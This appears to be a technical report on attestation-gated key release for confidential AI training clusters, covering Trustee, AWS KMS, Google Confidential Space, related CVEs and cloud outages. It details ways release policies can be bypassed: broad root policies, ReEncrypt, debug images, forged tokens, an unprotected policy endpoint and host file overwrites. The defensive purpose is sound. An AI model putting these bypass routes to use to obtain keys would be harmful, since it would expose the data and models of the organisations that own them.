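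NVIDIA describes a connectivity check for Trustee version 0.21.0 in which a client sends fake evidence and the service denies its request. This shows that the service works and rejects fake evidence, but it can give a false impression of safety because the default policy would still release the key to a genuine TEE running hostile software.

Trustee's client tool has a built-in `affirming` policy, which is a better starting point. The policy will usually refuse every guest until an administrator loads reference values. Anyone who uses the tool's `allow-all` option to get a first pod running has to remember to replace it.

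Administrators usually install Trustee on Kubernetes with the Trustee operator, a program that sets up and manages the service. The operator has a permissive profile for development, which allows every request, and a restricted profile for production. According to Red Hat, the restricted profile requires HTTPS, checks attestation tokens and enforces strict rules for each resource.

### Init-data and the identity of a guest

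The sample policy for the dataset key has a serious gap. Kata guests can boot identical software and then download different container images. Confidential Containers warns that two workloads can therefore produce interchangeable attestation reports, even if different parties operate them. An attacker could start an approved guest, run their own container in it, and pass both the affirming-status check and the executables check.

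Init-data can close this gap. It is a settings file that the user attaches to the pod's description and the host passes to the guest at boot. The *Initdata Specification* treats the host as untrusted, so the guest's evidence has to protect the file's integrity. On AMD SEV-SNP, the HostData field of the signed report holds the file's hash, and Intel TDX has similar fields. The guest can also send Trustee the file itself, so the resource policy can check individual settings.

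The init-data file can specify which signed container images may run. The guest checks each image's signature after downloading it and does not start any image that fails. A policy that requires this exact init-data therefore also restricts the containers, even though the boot measurements do not include them.

Init-data can also restrict what the host may do while the guest is running. Kata places an agent in each guest to carry out the host's requests, such as starting a container. In Schambach and colleagues' attack, an administrator uses one of these requests, `ExecProcessRequest`, to open a session inside a running confidential VM. An agent policy in the init-data can block this request. Kvant also recommends restricting requests to read a container's output, attach storage that the host controls, and replace the agent policy. If the host could replace the policy after boot, it could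 remove the restrictions without changing the launch measurement.

Users have to configure these protections. Red Hat warns that the agent policy is permissive by default and that production users have to override it through init-data.

Users can add their own fields, such as a unique ID for each guest or a workload class. A training company might label its guests "trainer" or "evaluator" and release the dataset key only to trainers. The hardware's signature shows which label the guest had at launch, but two problems remain.

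If a policy checks only the file's label, an attacker could keep the word "trainer" and remove the restrictions on `ExecProcessRequest`. The policy should require the hash of the whole file, or check every setting that affects security. Requiring whole-file hashes becomes awkward if each guest has its own ID in the file, because a thousand guests would then have a thousand different hashes.

Second, cluster administrators can see a pod's description, so the label is not a secret. An administrator can copy the complete file and start another guest with the same ID and the same hash. If the file's rules are strict, the copy can run only approved containers, which limits the harm, but the ID still does not prove that the copy is the machine the company intended to admit.

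The file can also contain Trustee's address and certificate. If a malicious host replaces them with those of a false broker, the file's hash changes, and a real broker that checks the hash will refuse the guest. The guest would still accept keys from the false broker, but it would not have the real dataset key, so the main danger is to data that reaches the guest by another route.

### Combining CPU and GPU evidence

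Trustee can check a server's GPUs in the same exchange as its CPU. Software in the guest detects the confidential devices and treats one, normally the CPU, as the primary device. It first collects evidence from the others, then includes a hash of that evidence in the CPU's signed report. If someone removed or replaced a GPU report in transit, the evidence would no longer match the hash.

The KBS separates the reports again so that the attestation service can assess each one. The resulting token has a separate section and trust vector for every device. The token for a server with one CPU device and eight GPUs would have nine sections and nine trust vectors.

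According to NVIDIA, Trustee sends GPU evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service by default. The customer then has to trust NVIDIA's service as well as its hardware. Red Hat's version 1.2 can verify AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX evidence offline, but it uses NVIDIA's remote service for GPUs. Red Hat supports GPU attestation in production, including when several GPUs in an NVIDIA DGX B200 server are attached to a single Intel TDX machine.

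A guest that authenticates with its token sends it in the header of a web request, and a token that covers many GPUs can exceed the header size limit. NVIDIA recommends a setting that produces a shorter token. An administrator who uses this setting should check that the resource policy does not rely on any claim the shorter token leaves out.

The resource policy also has to check the GPU results. The dataset policy above checks only `cpu0`, so it would release the key even if a GPU had a contraindicated rating. The policy could require an affirming status for the whole token, because under the IETF draft for this token format, the overall status can be no better than the worst device's. However, the overall status is optional, and a GPU that supplied no evidence would not lower it. For an eight-GPU server, a safer policy would require exactly eight GPU sections, all with an affirming status.

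The hash links the reports to each other, but altered guest software could include a report from a GPU outside the server. The evidence that the GPUs are in the server therefore has to come from the CPU's measurements of the guest software, as it does with the local verifier that Gu and colleagues describe.

The IETF draft *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal et al., 2026) proposes a token format for Azure machines that combine Intel TDX with NVIDIA GPUs. Kostal and colleagues want the broker to confirm that the CPU, the guest and the GPUs belong together before it releases a key. Separate trust vectors do not show this, because each one rates a single device. The July version has an optional claim for it, `ear_all_submods_bound`.

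### One token for each guest

With strict policies for the CPU, GPUs and init-data, a successful attestation is good evidence that one guest booted approved software with the expected GPUs. A training job also depends on the other guests, but the attestation token does not show how many of them have passed attestation, whether they belong to the same job, or whether the traffic between guests is encrypted.

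In the documented design, the resource policy receives the path of the requested resource and the requesting guest's token, but no count of earlier releases. A company could not use those inputs alone to enforce "release the checkpoint key to at most 1,000 nodes" or "wait until all 1,000 nodes have passed". Trustee supports plugins that produce resources on request, so a developer could write one that keeps a membership list, but that list would need protection against tampering and loss.

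Guests could also show their tokens to each other, since the protocol allows services other than the KBS to accept them. A guest could check Trustee's signature on a peer's token and use the peer's `tee-pubkey` to set up an encrypted connection. This would help two guests trust each other but would not stop an extra approved guest from joining the job. Projects such as C8s and Targon deal with key release across fleets of GPU servers.

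### Where Trustee keeps the secrets

Trustee applies the resource policy regardless of where it stores the secret, but people with access to the storage may be able to bypass the policy. The main options are:

| Storage | How Trustee uses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| File system (the default) | Keeps each resource as a file in its own directory | Anyone who can read the files can copy the keys |
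| HSM, through the PKCS11 interface | Stores the secret in the HSM and reads it back as plaintext | The secret leaves the HSM for each release |
| HashiCorp Vault or OpenBao | Reads the secret with a Vault access token | A thief with that token needs no attestation |
| Alibaba Cloud's key service | Finds the secret by the last part of its path | Different paths can lead to the same secret |

The HSM option provides less protection than its name suggests. The documented Trustee backend stores the finished secrets in the HSM, rather than a master key that unwraps other keys, so a program that compromises the KBS can read each secret as it passes through. According to a release list from Ecosyste.ms, version 0.13.0 replaced this backend with a separate PKCS11 plugin, so users should check the behaviour of their own version.

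Vault is a widely used program for storing credentials. Red Hat points out that it adds access controls, audit logs and encryption of stored secrets, so Trustee doesn't have to provide them. Using Vault also means trusting its administrators, because one with sufficient rights can read a key directly. NVIDIA's *HashiCorp Vault and Trustee KBS Joint Deployment Guide* describes this arrangement for FLARE, its federated learning software, which trains a shared model across several organisations.

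Alibaba's option can undermine a policy that separates customers or projects by repository, because Trustee ignores the repository and type when it looks up the secret. If a guest may read `public/keys/model` but not `private/keys/model`, it could still receive the private key through the permitted path, since both paths lead to a secret called `model`. Every secret in that store therefore needs a unique final name.

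Trustee can also load secrets from Azure Key Vault. The project's guide does this without Secure Key Release: Azure gives the secrets to Trustee's account, and Trustee checks attestation before passing them on. The guide assigns that account the Key Vault Administrator role, which is far broader than permission to read two secrets. A production setup should give it a narrower role.

### The administrator key

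An administrator configures Trustee by signing requests to its management interface with a private key. Anyone who holds this key can add secrets, replace either policy, and register new reference values. A thief who has it can set the `allow-all` policy and download every resource whose path they know. They don't need a TEE, because that policy also accepts fake evidence.

The Docker Compose installation automatically creates the key and saves it in `kbs/config/private.key`, in the same directory tree as the broker's configuration. The administrator should move it to a separate, protected machine. Unlike Azure's immutable release policies, Trustee's policies can be changed by anyone who holds the private key, so the key must be as secure as the most valuable secret in the broker.

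On Kubernetes, the Trustee operator stores the policies and reference values in ConfigMaps, which are Kubernetes configuration records. Anyone with permission to edit them can change the release rules with a standard `kubectl` command, without the administrator key. The operator can also load Trustee's resources from Kubernetes secrets, so someone who can read the cluster's secrets may be able to get those resources without changing the rules.

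The reference value service has a separate management tool that does not use the administrator key. The service generally expects signed messages, but it also accepts an unsigned sample format for testing, which is on by default. An attacker who can reach the service over the network may be able to register the measurements of malicious software as known-good. Administrators should block outside access to the service and disable the sample format in production.

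### Running Trustee in a trusted environment

Confidential Containers instructs users to run Trustee in a trusted environment, such as their own server, a trusted third party's machine or another TEE. If they use the Trustee operator, they have to trust the whole Kubernetes cluster. A company that rents a training cluster should therefore run Trustee outside that cluster. If the host's administrators also controlled Trustee's cluster, they could read the keys or change the policies without attacking the protected guests.

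Running Trustee inside a TEE could reduce this dependence on its administrators. According to the project's documentation, official support for running it in Confidential Containers is still in development. NVIDIA's instructions for the newer version 0.21.0 use ordinary Docker containers and do not cover this arrangement.

Kvant already runs Trustee in a TEE, on an IBM LinuxONE machine with IBM's Secure Execution technology. Its protected containers run on OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. If the containers use AMD or Intel processors, a flaw in those processors' TEEs would not automatically expose the broker. Kvant, the provider, calls the result "close to unbreakable" but does not explain how a customer can verify the Trustee instance. Someone outside Trustee still has to check the broker's evidence and supply its first secrets.

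The broker's own software also needs a fixed version. NVIDIA warns that the installation file for Trustee 0.21.0 downloads whichever container images currently have the label `latest`, so the same instructions could install different versions of the broker on different days. NVIDIA lists exact image identifiers to use instead. Without them, a company that carefully verifies its training software might still accept an unreviewed update to the service that holds its keys.

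### Running several copies

The Trustee operator starts one copy of the service by default, so if that copy fails, new and restarted guests cannot get secrets from it. Confidential Containers' February 2026 guide tells administrators to run more copies for high availability, but the copies must have the same secrets, policies and sessions.

Trustee's developers discuss the problem in *RFC: Trustee support High Availability*, an undated exchange on GitHub. They note that secrets in an external key service survive the loss of a Trustee pod, but policy files stored inside the pod are lost. One developer suggests making Trustee stateless at first and later moving its data to a database. Another points out that ordinary Kubernetes storage would make replication easier but would expose the broker's data to the cluster's control software, which running Trustee in a TEE is supposed to prevent.

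The Trustee operator's ConfigMaps partly solve this problem because a replacement pod can load the same policies from them. A policy change made through the management interface might still reach only one copy of the broker unless the copies share storage.

Session cookies could cause similar trouble. The KBS uses the cookie to find the challenge it sent and the guest's attestation result, so another copy needs the same record to continue the session. An attestation token should be easier to share, because any copy that trusts the signing key can check it. Neither the February guide nor NVIDIA's instructions for version 0.21.0 explain how several copies handle sessions. Before relying on replication, an administrator should test it by shutting down one copy while guests are requesting keys, including a guest that has received a challenge but hasn't yet replied.

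## Attestation conditions in the AWS and Google key services

Azure and Trustee each have a dedicated policy for releasing keys. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google instead add attestation to their clouds' ordinary access rules. This lets administrators use tools they already know, but ordinary access rules often allow several routes to the same key. If one route lacks the attestation condition, an attacker can use that route.

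### A Decrypt call on AWS

AWS Key Management Service (KMS) decrypts on request. Its master keys never leave the service, as Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), a security company's review, explains. To read an encrypted file, a machine asks KMS to unwrap that file's data key:

1. A program on the machine creates a key pair and requests an attestation document, AWS's form of evidence. The document contains the public key, a timestamp and a set of measurements in numbered registers (PCRs). Nitro, the system of chips and software on which AWS runs its virtual machines, signs it.

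2. The program sends KMS a `Decrypt` request with the wrapped data key, and puts the attestation document in a field called `Recipient`. It also needs ordinary credentials for a role in AWS's Identity and Access Management system (IAM).

3. KMS checks the signature and rejects any document more than five minutes old.

4. KMS applies the access rules for the master key. Conditions whose names begin with `kms:RecipientAttestation` compare the measurements with approved values.

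5. If the rules allow the request, KMS unwraps the data key and encrypts it under the public key from the document. AWS accepts only one algorithm for this step, RSA-OAEP with SHA-256. The result comes back in a field called `CiphertextForRecipient`, and the usual plaintext field is empty.

`GenerateDataKey` works the same way, except that KMS creates a new data key and returns two encrypted copies, one that the machine can decrypt and one encrypted under the master key. A training node could encrypt a checkpoint with the data key and store the second copy beside the file. A node that later restores the checkpoint sends that copy to `Decrypt`. Each call counts towards the account's request quota. AWS CloudTrail logs the measurements in attested requests.

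The five-minute limit restricts replay less precisely than a nonce would. KMS ignores the document's nonce field, and nothing ties the document to a particular request. A malicious host with IAM credentials and a copied document could therefore attach it to other requests for five minutes. The host could not read the responses, but Trail of Bits warns that it could pass them to the program and confuse it. The program can prevent this by opening the TLS connection to KMS itself and trusting only the Amazon certificate included in its measured software.

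The attestation check also does not show who encrypted the data. `Encrypt` requests cannot carry an attestation document, so anyone with ordinary permission to call `Encrypt` can wrap their own data key. If they can also write to the storage, they can replace a training dataset with one they prepared, and the nodes will decrypt it without an error. Trail of Bits recommends withdrawing that permission from everyone outside the enclave after the initial setup.

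### Nitro Enclaves and NitroTPM

KMS accepts attestation documents from two sources, one of which is a Nitro Enclave. An enclave is an isolated virtual machine that takes some of the processor cores and memory of an ordinary rented machine, called an EC2 instance. It has no network connection of its own, so that instance relays its traffic. The main condition, `kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384`, requires a particular hash of the enclave's image. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* also lists conditions for individual registers, such as PCR1, which covers the kernel and the boot process.

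Enclaves have no GPUs, which rules them out for most training. In September 2025, AWS (2025) released EC2 instance attestation, which covers a whole instance, including its GPU drivers and training software. It relies on NitroTPM, a virtual TPM, and on specially built disk images called Attestable AMIs.

According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, three registers identify such an image:

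| Register | What it measures | Use in a policy |
|---|---|---|
| PCR4 | The boot program, which contains hashes of the software it may load | Identifies one exact image, together with PCR12 |
| PCR12 | The command line passed to the boot program | Shows that nobody changed the boot options |
| PCR7 | The Secure Boot policy, including the customer's signing certificate | Accepts every image signed with that certificate |

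PCR7 makes updates easier because the policy can stay the same, but old images with known flaws still pass until the customer changes the certificate and updates the policy.

PCR4 identifies the boot program in a NitroTPM attestation document but the parent instance in a Nitro Enclave's. The condition key for NitroTPM is `kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR4`, while the one for enclaves is `kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR4`. A rule copied from an enclave tutorial would refuse every NitroTPM request.

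Instance attestation also depends more on how the customer configures the image. The program that requests a NitroTPM document chooses its public key, so an administrator who can log in with sufficient privileges could request a valid document with their own public key and decrypt the key service's response elsewhere. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* recommends an image with no interactive access and provides a sample, but customers must maintain that restriction in the images they build.

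Debug mode in enclaves creates a similar danger. *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a tutorial from the confidential-computing company Anjuna, notes that debug enclaves report zeros for every measurement except the parent's IAM role and instance ID. The tutorial starts with a test policy that accepts an all-zero PCR0. If someone left that rule in place, any debug enclave with the right role could use the key, whatever software it ran.

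### GPU and Trainium instances

As of July 2026, AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists most of AWS's current training machines. These include the NVIDIA-based P5, P5e, P5en, P6-B200, P6-B300 and P6e-GB200, and the Trn2 and Trn2u, which use AWS's own AI chip, Trainium. The list does not include Trn3 or the older P4 and Trn1 machines.

A P5 server with eight H100 GPUs can therefore obtain a data key as a single attested machine. The attestation document covers the instance's boot software, but AWS does not describe any register that records a GPU's identity or whether its confidential mode is on. A KMS condition cannot require the GPU evidence that Trustee collects, so the customer has to trust AWS to attach genuine GPUs and keep other parties out of GPU memory.

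### Permissions that bypass the condition

An `Allow` statement with an attestation condition limits only the access which that statement grants. AWS permits a request if any applicable statement allows it and none denies it. Trail of Bits gives an example of a key policy that looks safe but probably isn't. Its second statement lets an enclave's role decrypt only if PCR0 matches. Its first is:

```json
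{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::599412696120:root" },
  "Action": "kms:*",
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

In a key policy, `root` lets the whole account, not just its root user, use IAM policies to grant access to the key. An administrator can give their own role `kms:Decrypt`, leave out the `Recipient` field, and receive the data key in plaintext on a laptop. If the customer does not supply a key policy, AWS creates one that allows IAM policies to grant every action, including `Decrypt`.

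AWS suggests replacing `kms:*` in that statement with `NotAction: kms:Decrypt`, which allows everything except decryption. An administrator could still get around the condition with `ReEncrypt`, which does not support attestation. It makes KMS unwrap a data key under one master key and wrap it under another, so the administrator could move the data key to a master key without conditions and decrypt it there.

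An explicit `Deny` is safer because it overrides every `Allow`. Containment Chamber's *AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal*, the documentation of a small software project, has a `Deny` that blocks decryption and `ReEncrypt` when the request has no enclave measurement. However, the `Deny` checks only whether a measurement is present. If another statement allowed decryption without conditions, an attacker could run their own enclave with hostile software and pass. For NitroTPM machines, this version also refuses the wrong measurement:

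```json
{
  "Sid": "DenyUnlessApprovedBootProgram",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": [
    "kms:Decrypt",
    "kms:GenerateDataKey",
    "kms:GenerateDataKeyPair",
    "kms:ReEncryptFrom"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEqualsIgnoreCase": {
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR4": "<approved value>"
    }
  }
}
```

In AWS policies, a "not equals" test also succeeds when the value is missing, so the `Deny` statement blocks requests without an attestation document and requests from unapproved software. It always blocks `ReEncrypt` from this master key. PCR12 needs a separate `Deny` statement, because a single condition that tested both registers would apply only when both were wrong. During an update, the administrator can list the old and new values together and remove the old one afterwards.

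The policy still needs an `Allow` statement for the nodes' role. Containment Chamber points out that two clusters with the same image and the same role can decrypt each other's secrets, because their measurements are identical. A company that runs several training jobs from one image should give each job its own role and limit each key to one role.

The cloud security scanner Prowler has a check called *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced*. For keys it recognises as belonging to enclaves, it reports any `Allow` statement that covers a sensitive action without an attestation condition. By that description, it would also report a policy that keeps the broad `root` statement and relies on a `Deny` to enforce attestation, so someone has to review the results.

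None of this stops a person who can replace the key policy. Containment Chamber gives its key administrators no right to decrypt, but they can edit the policy and remove the `Deny`. Trail of Bits shows a statement that forbids everyone from changing the policy. As with an immutable policy on Azure, a software update that changes the measurement then requires a new key. The AWS restriction is less final than Azure's, since the key's owner can ask AWS Support to restore the default policy. Trail of Bits did not know how AWS authenticates such requests.

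### Trust in AWS itself

AWS says its own staff have no access to customers' running machines. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of a company talk, attributes this "zero operator access" to custom chips and a small hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. AWS presents instance attestation, by contrast, as a way to verify that a customer's own administrators and users are locked out.

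The attestation condition gives little independent protection against AWS, because AWS signs the evidence, verifies it and holds the master key. PCR0 and PCR1 in a NitroTPM attestation document would normally measure the first boot code, which AWS controls. AWS keeps both values constant so that it can update this code, which means a customer cannot detect changes to it from the document. According to Trail of Bits, KMS most likely terminates TLS connections and encrypts responses to the attested key outside the HSM, where an AWS insider could in theory intercept data keys.

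AWS KMS accepts attestation documents only from Nitro Enclaves or NitroTPM. Some EC2 machines also offer AMD SEV-SNP, which provides a report signed by AMD's hardware. Canonical's *Launch and attest AMD SEV-SNP instances with Ubuntu 24.04 on AWS* explains how to obtain this report, but a customer who wants to rely on it needs a different key broker.

The KMS condition is therefore a strong defence against stolen credentials and the customer's own administrators, provided the policy has no gaps. It would not stop AWS from releasing a key if the company chose to or a government ordered it to.

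### Google's token exchange

Google's equivalent is Confidential Space, a hardened operating system image that runs a customer's container in a confidential VM. It was designed for organisations that want to combine data without showing it to each other, so the key's owner and the machine's operator are often different companies. A release has these steps:

1. A launcher program in the VM collects evidence and sends it to Google Cloud Attestation, which returns an attestation token. The launcher fetches a new one every hour.

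2. The workload presents the token to a workload identity pool, a Google Cloud feature that lets outside identities request access. The key's owner sets up the pool.

3. The pool tests the token's claims against a condition in Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for true-or-false rules.

4. If the condition is true, Google returns an access token. The owner can give the workload's identity direct permission to use the key, or let it act as a service account, which is a Google account for software. Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* takes the second approach to protect a machine-learning model from an untrusted operator.

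5. The workload sends the access token and a wrapped data key to Cloud KMS, Google's key service. Cloud KMS checks that the account has permission to decrypt and returns the data key.

The master key stays in the key service on both platforms. AWS KMS checks the attestation itself, but on Google Cloud the workload identity pool checks it, and Cloud KMS checks only that the account is authorised.

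A CEL condition for a training container could combine five claims from Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*:

```text
assertion.swname == "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE"
&& "STABLE" in assertion.submods.confidential_space.support_attributes
&& assertion.submods.container.image_digest == "sha256:<approved container>"
&& assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.cc_mode == "ON"
&& "trainer@example-project.iam.gserviceaccount.com"
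     in assertion.google_service_accounts
```

The first line requires Google's Confidential Space system, and the third line requires one exact container. The last line specifies the account that must run the workload, which excludes an outsider who starts the same container in their own project.

The `STABLE` line is easy to leave out. NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed Confidential Space, found that a rule for access to AWS resources could admit a workload running on a debug image if it omitted this line. The same omission is dangerous in a rule for key release, because debug images lack the protections of production images.

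Operators can set environment variables that the container's author has allowed, and the container's hash doesn't cover these settings. A variable could, for example, determine where the program writes its output. The token includes these overrides, so the condition can test them too.

For Intel TDX machines, the `gcp_attester_tcb_status` claim shows that the processor's security version was current when Google began to roll it out. Google does not guarantee that the version still matches Intel's latest requirements.

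Customers with TDX machines can choose Intel Trust Authority as the verifier instead of Google's service, but Google still runs the pool, the access rules and the key service.

Ordinary permissions can also bypass Google's attestation check. Cloud KMS will decrypt data without attestation for an administrator who has decrypt permission on the key. If the workload gets its access through a service account, anyone else who can act as that account gets the same access. Granting the permission directly to the workload's identity in the pool avoids this second problem.

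### Bearer tokens and attested keys

The access token from the pool is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it. Cloud KMS returns the data key to the caller and cannot check whether the request came from the confidential VM or from another machine with a stolen token. AWS encrypts its response to a public key in the attestation document, so intercepting the request or the response is not enough to obtain the key.

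| What the thief has | AWS, with no gaps in the policy | Google Confidential Space |
|---|---|---|
| The credentials that the workload uses to call the key service | Cannot decrypt without an acceptable attestation document | Can decrypt from anywhere until the access token expires |
| The attestation document or token | Also needs IAM credentials, and still cannot read the answer | Can exchange it for an access token until it expires |
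| Control of the program inside the TEE | Can obtain the data keys | Can obtain the data keys |

The host cannot easily read Google's tokens, because the VM encrypts its memory and its connections to Google's services. A leak is more likely to come from the workload. For instance, Confidential Space can send a container's output to Google's logging service, so if a training program printed its access token in an error message while logging was on, anyone with access to the logs could use it to decrypt data keys while the token remained valid.

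Google warns of a related attack on workloads that attest to services outside Google Cloud, in which an attacker intercepts an unprotected request for an attestation token and impersonates the workload. It recommends putting a value derived from the TLS session into the token as a nonce, which ties the token to that connection. An owner who runs a separate broker could use this method and encrypt the key to the workload, but would give up the simpler arrangement with Cloud KMS.

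The sample attestation token in Google's documentation lasts one hour, while an AWS attestation document lasts five minutes. Google's token carries the same risk as Azure's eight-hour token, but for a shorter time.

### Google's GPU limits

Confidential Space supports only NVIDIA's H100 GPU, on the single-GPU machine type `a3-highgpu-1g`. Google says the `cc_mode` claim in the sample condition attests only to the GPU's driver, not to the whole device. Confidential VMs outside Confidential Space can also use the G4 machine, which has an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* listed this option as a preview in August 2026. Google Cloud's *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes* gives the same limit of one H100 per node for Google's Kubernetes service.

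The rental terms for these H100 machines also suit short jobs better than long ones. Customers have to use either spot machines, which Google can reclaim, or flex-start, which provides machines for at most seven days. Customers would have to replace every node at least once during a run of several weeks, and each new node would have to pass attestation before loading a checkpoint.

Google Cloud's *Deploy workloads* lists another reason restarts can fail, a known fault in which GPU attestation reports a mismatched measurement. Restarting from inside the VM does not clear the fault, so the operator has to stop the VM completely and start it again. A job on 1,024 H100s would need 1,024 of these VMs, each with one GPU and its own token exchange, compared with 128 eight-GPU P5 servers on AWS.

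## Broker failures: forged tokens, an unprotected policy endpoint and outages

A key broker can be a single point of failure in two ways. An attacker who compromises it can obtain every key it holds, and an outage forces every machine that needs a key to wait. Protecting against one danger can increase the other. Running the broker on one locked-down server limits the opportunities for attack, but no keys can be released when that server fails. Running ten copies would keep keys available if one server failed, but an attacker who broke into any of the ten could obtain all the keys.

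### A token with its own checking key

A broker that relies on an attestation token has to check the verifier's signature with the verifier's public key. The broker should get that key from a source it already trusts, as Azure Key Vault does.

In version 0.8.0 of Trustee, the Confidential Containers broker, the token itself contained the public key for checking its signature. OSV's *CVE-2024-51997* (2024), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, explains that an attacker between the verifier and the broker could replace this key, change the token's contents and sign the result. The new signature matched the new key, so the check succeeded. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in an international catalogue.)

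The failure occurred between steps 4 and 5 of the release sequence. The verifier could check the evidence correctly, but the broker could not distinguish the verifier's token from a forged one. Sound hardware did not help, because the hardware signs the evidence, while the broker applies its release policy to the token. A stricter policy would not have helped either, since the attacker could put whatever claims it required into the forged token.

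OSV rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity and lists no workaround, so users had to upgrade to version 0.8.2. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-51997*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated exploitation as "none".

### The unprotected policy endpoint

Trustee's management interface receives new attestation policies at one endpoint, an address that accepts one type of request. OSV's *CVE-2025-61779* (2025) reports that versions before 0.15.0 did not check whether the sender had the administrator's key, so anyone who could reach the endpoint could replace the policy.

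This flaw undermined step 4, the verifier's check of the measurements. If an attacker installed a policy that rated all software as affirming, a machine with hostile software could send accurate, properly signed evidence and still pass. A resource policy that required only affirming ratings would then release the key. The attacker would still need a genuine TEE, but anyone can rent one.

The flaw has a severity score of 8.7. Another vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-61779* (2025), shows that this score reflects a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability. That assessment is too narrow for a key broker, because whoever controls the attestation policy can influence which machines read the keys. An attacker could also use the flaw to cause an outage by installing a policy that rates every guest as untrustworthy.

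According to the GCVE record, CISA assessed on 10 October 2025, the day after the flaw was published, that a proof of concept existed and that attackers could automate the attack. In October 2026, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical forecast, put the chance of exploitation at about 0.4%. Neither the assessment nor the forecast indicates a known attack, but a company that lost a key this way might not notice or might not tell anyone.

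OSV lists affected versions from 0.5.0 to 0.14.0. An administrator who upgraded to 0.8.2 in November 2024 to fix the token flaw would still have had the open endpoint, which became public knowledge eleven months later. Guests contact the same service for their keys, so a firewall could have reduced the risk only if it filtered requests by type.

Running Trustee inside a TEE, as Kvant does, would not have prevented either flaw. Attestation would have confirmed that the broker was running the expected version of Trustee, but that version contained the flaws. This is one argument for broker designs that limit how much any single operator or service can do.

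### Guests that pass attestation and run something else

A broker that works correctly can still release a key to the wrong software if the guest has a flaw. Kata Containers, which runs each Kubernetes pod in its own VM, has had two such flaws.

CVE-2025-58354 involves init-data, the guest's settings file. The processor signs whatever hash the host supplies for this file, so software in the guest has to check that the file it received matches the hash. According to *CVE-2025-58354* (2025), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, a malicious host could make guests on Intel TDX machines skip this check in Kata versions up to 3.20.0. The host could then run any workload, and Trustee would still receive a genuine report with an approved hash and release the key.

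INCIBE rates this flaw's severity at 6.9, and Kata fixed it in version 3.21.0. Cybersecurity Help's *Improper Check for Unusual or Exceptional Conditions in Kata Containers* (2026) reports that the flaw affects only guests that load their attestation software from a disk image, which they check as they read it. Guests that load it into memory as part of the initial boot files are unaffected. Cybersecurity Help knew of no public exploit.

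CVE-2026-41326 let a host change a guest's files after attestation. Kata lets the host copy certain files into a guest, and the agent policy is supposed to restrict these transfers. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD, 2026), an oversight in the policy in versions 3.4.0 to 3.28.0 let an untrusted host write anywhere in the workload's image, so it could replace programs and extract data. The attestation evidence may have been correct when the broker released the key, and checking the launch measurements again later would not have revealed the replaced programs.

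Red Hat's *CVE-2026-41326* gives a severity of 8.8, while NVD gives 8.2. The scores differ partly because Red Hat assumes the attacker needs local access to the machine and NVD does not. That assumption matters little on a rented cluster, where the host's administrators already have local access. Red Hat lists no mitigation that meets its standards, so its users need the fix in version 3.29.0. In GCVE's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026), CISA reports a proof of concept but considers the attack hard to automate.

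Contrast, another product that runs confidential containers, inherited this flaw and fixed it in version 1.19.1. The advisory in CVELogic's *Contras Affected by CopyFile Policy Subversion via Symlinks* (2026) warns that content from the host is still generally untrustworthy after the fix.

Attestation evidence covers only what the hardware measured and any values the host or guest placed in the report. After the broker releases a key, the key's safety depends on the guest software continuing to reject unauthorised changes.

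Even after an administrator installs the patch, a malicious host can boot the vulnerable image until the administrator removes that image's reference value. *CVE-2025-58354*, by the security company SentinelOne, advises users to rebuild the guest image and then replace Trustee's reference values. On a large cluster, an administrator who removes the old values too early will lock out any node that restarts with the old image.

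### Outages that interrupted key release

Four cloud incidents show how key release can stop without an attack. The table draws on Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident*, a copy of Google's notice; AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025); and Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). The durations cover each incident as a whole, and individual customers may have had shorter interruptions.

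| Incident | Duration | Cause | Effect on key release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, us-east1, 18 July 2025 | Up to 1 hour 57 minutes | Mistake during planned hardware maintenance | Errors and delays in Cloud KMS, Cloud HSM and Cloud External Key Manager |
| AWS, us-east-1, 19–20 October 2025 | 14 hours 32 minutes | Fault in the automated address records of DynamoDB, a database service | Errors in the service that issues temporary credentials; failures in an outside key service that runs on AWS |
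| Azure, East US and West US, 3 February 2026 | 5 hours 57 minutes | Surge of requests during recovery from an earlier fault | Failures to issue the identity tokens that VMs need to request keys |
| Azure, West US, 7–8 February 2026 | 20 hours 26 minutes | Power loss at a data centre | Intermittent authentication and retrieval failures in Key Vault; some confidential VMs could not start |

Google's External Key Manager lets customers use keys they keep outside Google's systems. Its presence on the list means that customers who move a key to another company still depend on Google, because the requests travel through Google's service.

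In its summary, AWS reports errors in the Security Token Service, which issues temporary credentials for roles, during two periods of 88 minutes each. A machine without valid credentials cannot call KMS, even if KMS is working. AWS does not name KMS among the failures in the summary, but the full list is in a separate event history.

The outside key service was ZeroKMS, which CipherStash operates. CipherStash's status page, *Ongoing ZeroKMS availability issues in us-east-1* (2025), links the problems with creating and retrieving keys to errors in AWS Lambda, which runs ZeroKMS's code. A company that runs its own Trustee on cloud machines would similarly depend on its cloud provider.

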